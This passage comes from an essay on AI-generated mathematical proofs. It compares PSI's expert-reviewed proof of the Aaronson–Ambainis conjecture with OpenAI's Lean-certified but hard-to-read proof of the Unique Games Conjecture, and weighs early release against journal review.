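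A month without a journal decision means little in this field. *Theory of Computing* received Aaronson and Ambainis's paper on 22 October 2012 and published it on 12 August 2014, almost 22 months later. At that pace, a paper submitted on the day of PSI's announcement would appear in late August 2028.

Aaronson and Ambainis revised their paper during the long interval between preprint and publication. In a note on one revision, they report that they "fixed several significant errors (which were indeed fixable)". The same revision improved another of the paper's main results, lowering an exponent from 9 to 7. It is hard to know how much referees contributed to these changes and how much other readers did.

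Blanc and colleagues have already done part of a referee's job. They followed the argument, sent comments and worked out how each step relates to earlier research, none of which Lean's kernel can do. But PSI approached them, on Aaronson's recommendation, and decided which of their remarks to print. Nothing suggests that the readers held back criticism, and they put their names to a full proof. At a journal, an editor chooses the referees, usually keeps their names from the author, and can reject the paper on their advice, so journal review would add a judgement that PSI doesn't control.

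### A certified proof that experts could not read

A month before PSI's announcement, OpenAI had published a proof, with a Lean certificate, that hardly anyone could follow. It settled Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of either one determines what the other must be. The conjecture is that, for every small $\varepsilon > 0$, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$.

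The Max Cut problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The best known efficient method guarantees about 87.8 percent of the optimum. If the conjecture holds, doing better in general is NP-hard, and so is beating the standard methods for many other optimization problems.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October as one of 372 results, by the count in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson wrote the next day that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, because it had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost none of the results had yet been understood by any human.

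His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. In text messages from the first evening, she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining how the proof got around known impossibility results, and many of the citations seemed irrelevant. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra for the two basic guarantees of one central component, namely what happens to games that are nearly satisfiable and what happens to the rest. Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. The construction used an encoding unlike any she knew from earlier hardness proofs.

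These were one reader's first impressions, and a proof can become much clearer after a few months of work. Mathematicians usually learn from a proof both that a result is true and how to apply the method elsewhere. After 6 October, researchers could treat the conjecture as true and build on it, provided that the Lean statement was right, but they had almost no guidance for adapting the method to other problems.

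Experts understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture within weeks. One reason may be that they recognized many of its ingredients, such as Reimer's lemma and fractional certificates. It may also have helped that Turturean had reviewed and edited the model's draft, and that PSI had let specialists comment before it published. The clearest sign that experts understood the proof is that the Stony Brook group put its key inequality to a new use four days later.

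The Lean check also mattered more for the Unique Games Conjecture than for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true, so the check had to settle a disagreement with little help from human readers. Most people already expected the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture to be true, and human readers could also confirm the proof.

### Announcing early or waiting

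OpenAI released its results on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Releasing them went further than announcing a formally checked proof early, because many of the results had not been formally checked. According to OpenAI's notes, as relayed by the web page *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the papers were at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

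Xena reports that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, and mentions no retractions among those with code. This suggests that formal checking helps, but the evidence is weak. About 45 percent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, so at the same rate one would expect only two or three retractions among the papers with code. The three retractions also may not be independent, since they were all due to a sign error.

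There is a good argument for publishing early, even without a formal check. Ivanishvili could find the flaw in Keller and Klein's 2019 paper within weeks because they had posted it publicly. Secrecy also hurts other researchers. The Stony Brook group was still looking for its missing ingredient during the weeks when PSI, Aaronson and the four readers already knew of a proof.

According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began receiving messages on 11 September about an alleged OpenAI proof. The messages suggested that anyone with results of their own should publish them now, and three computer scientists rushed to do so. OpenAI's release came more than three weeks later.

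Xena argues that readers should test AI-generated Lean code before they rely on it. For many papers in OpenAI's release, nobody had yet done this systematically, although the post gives no reason to expect failures. This is a reason to withhold belief, which a company can address by publishing the code, as PSI did. Waiting for journal review would not necessarily help, because a referee who reads only the paper doesn't see the formal statement.

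Early publication does have a drawback, as Keller and Klein's apology to the community shows. For three weeks, people believed a false proof, and some of them spent time studying it. A formal check before posting would have spared them that while leaving the paper just as open to scrutiny. But a formal check doesn't spare readers the work of understanding an unreadable text. If a company publishes a certified proof that nobody can follow, it leaves that work to others, and Moshkovitz's messages give an idea of how much there can be.

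A correct theorem can still be misread after either kind of review. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only a type of quantum advantage that he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist.
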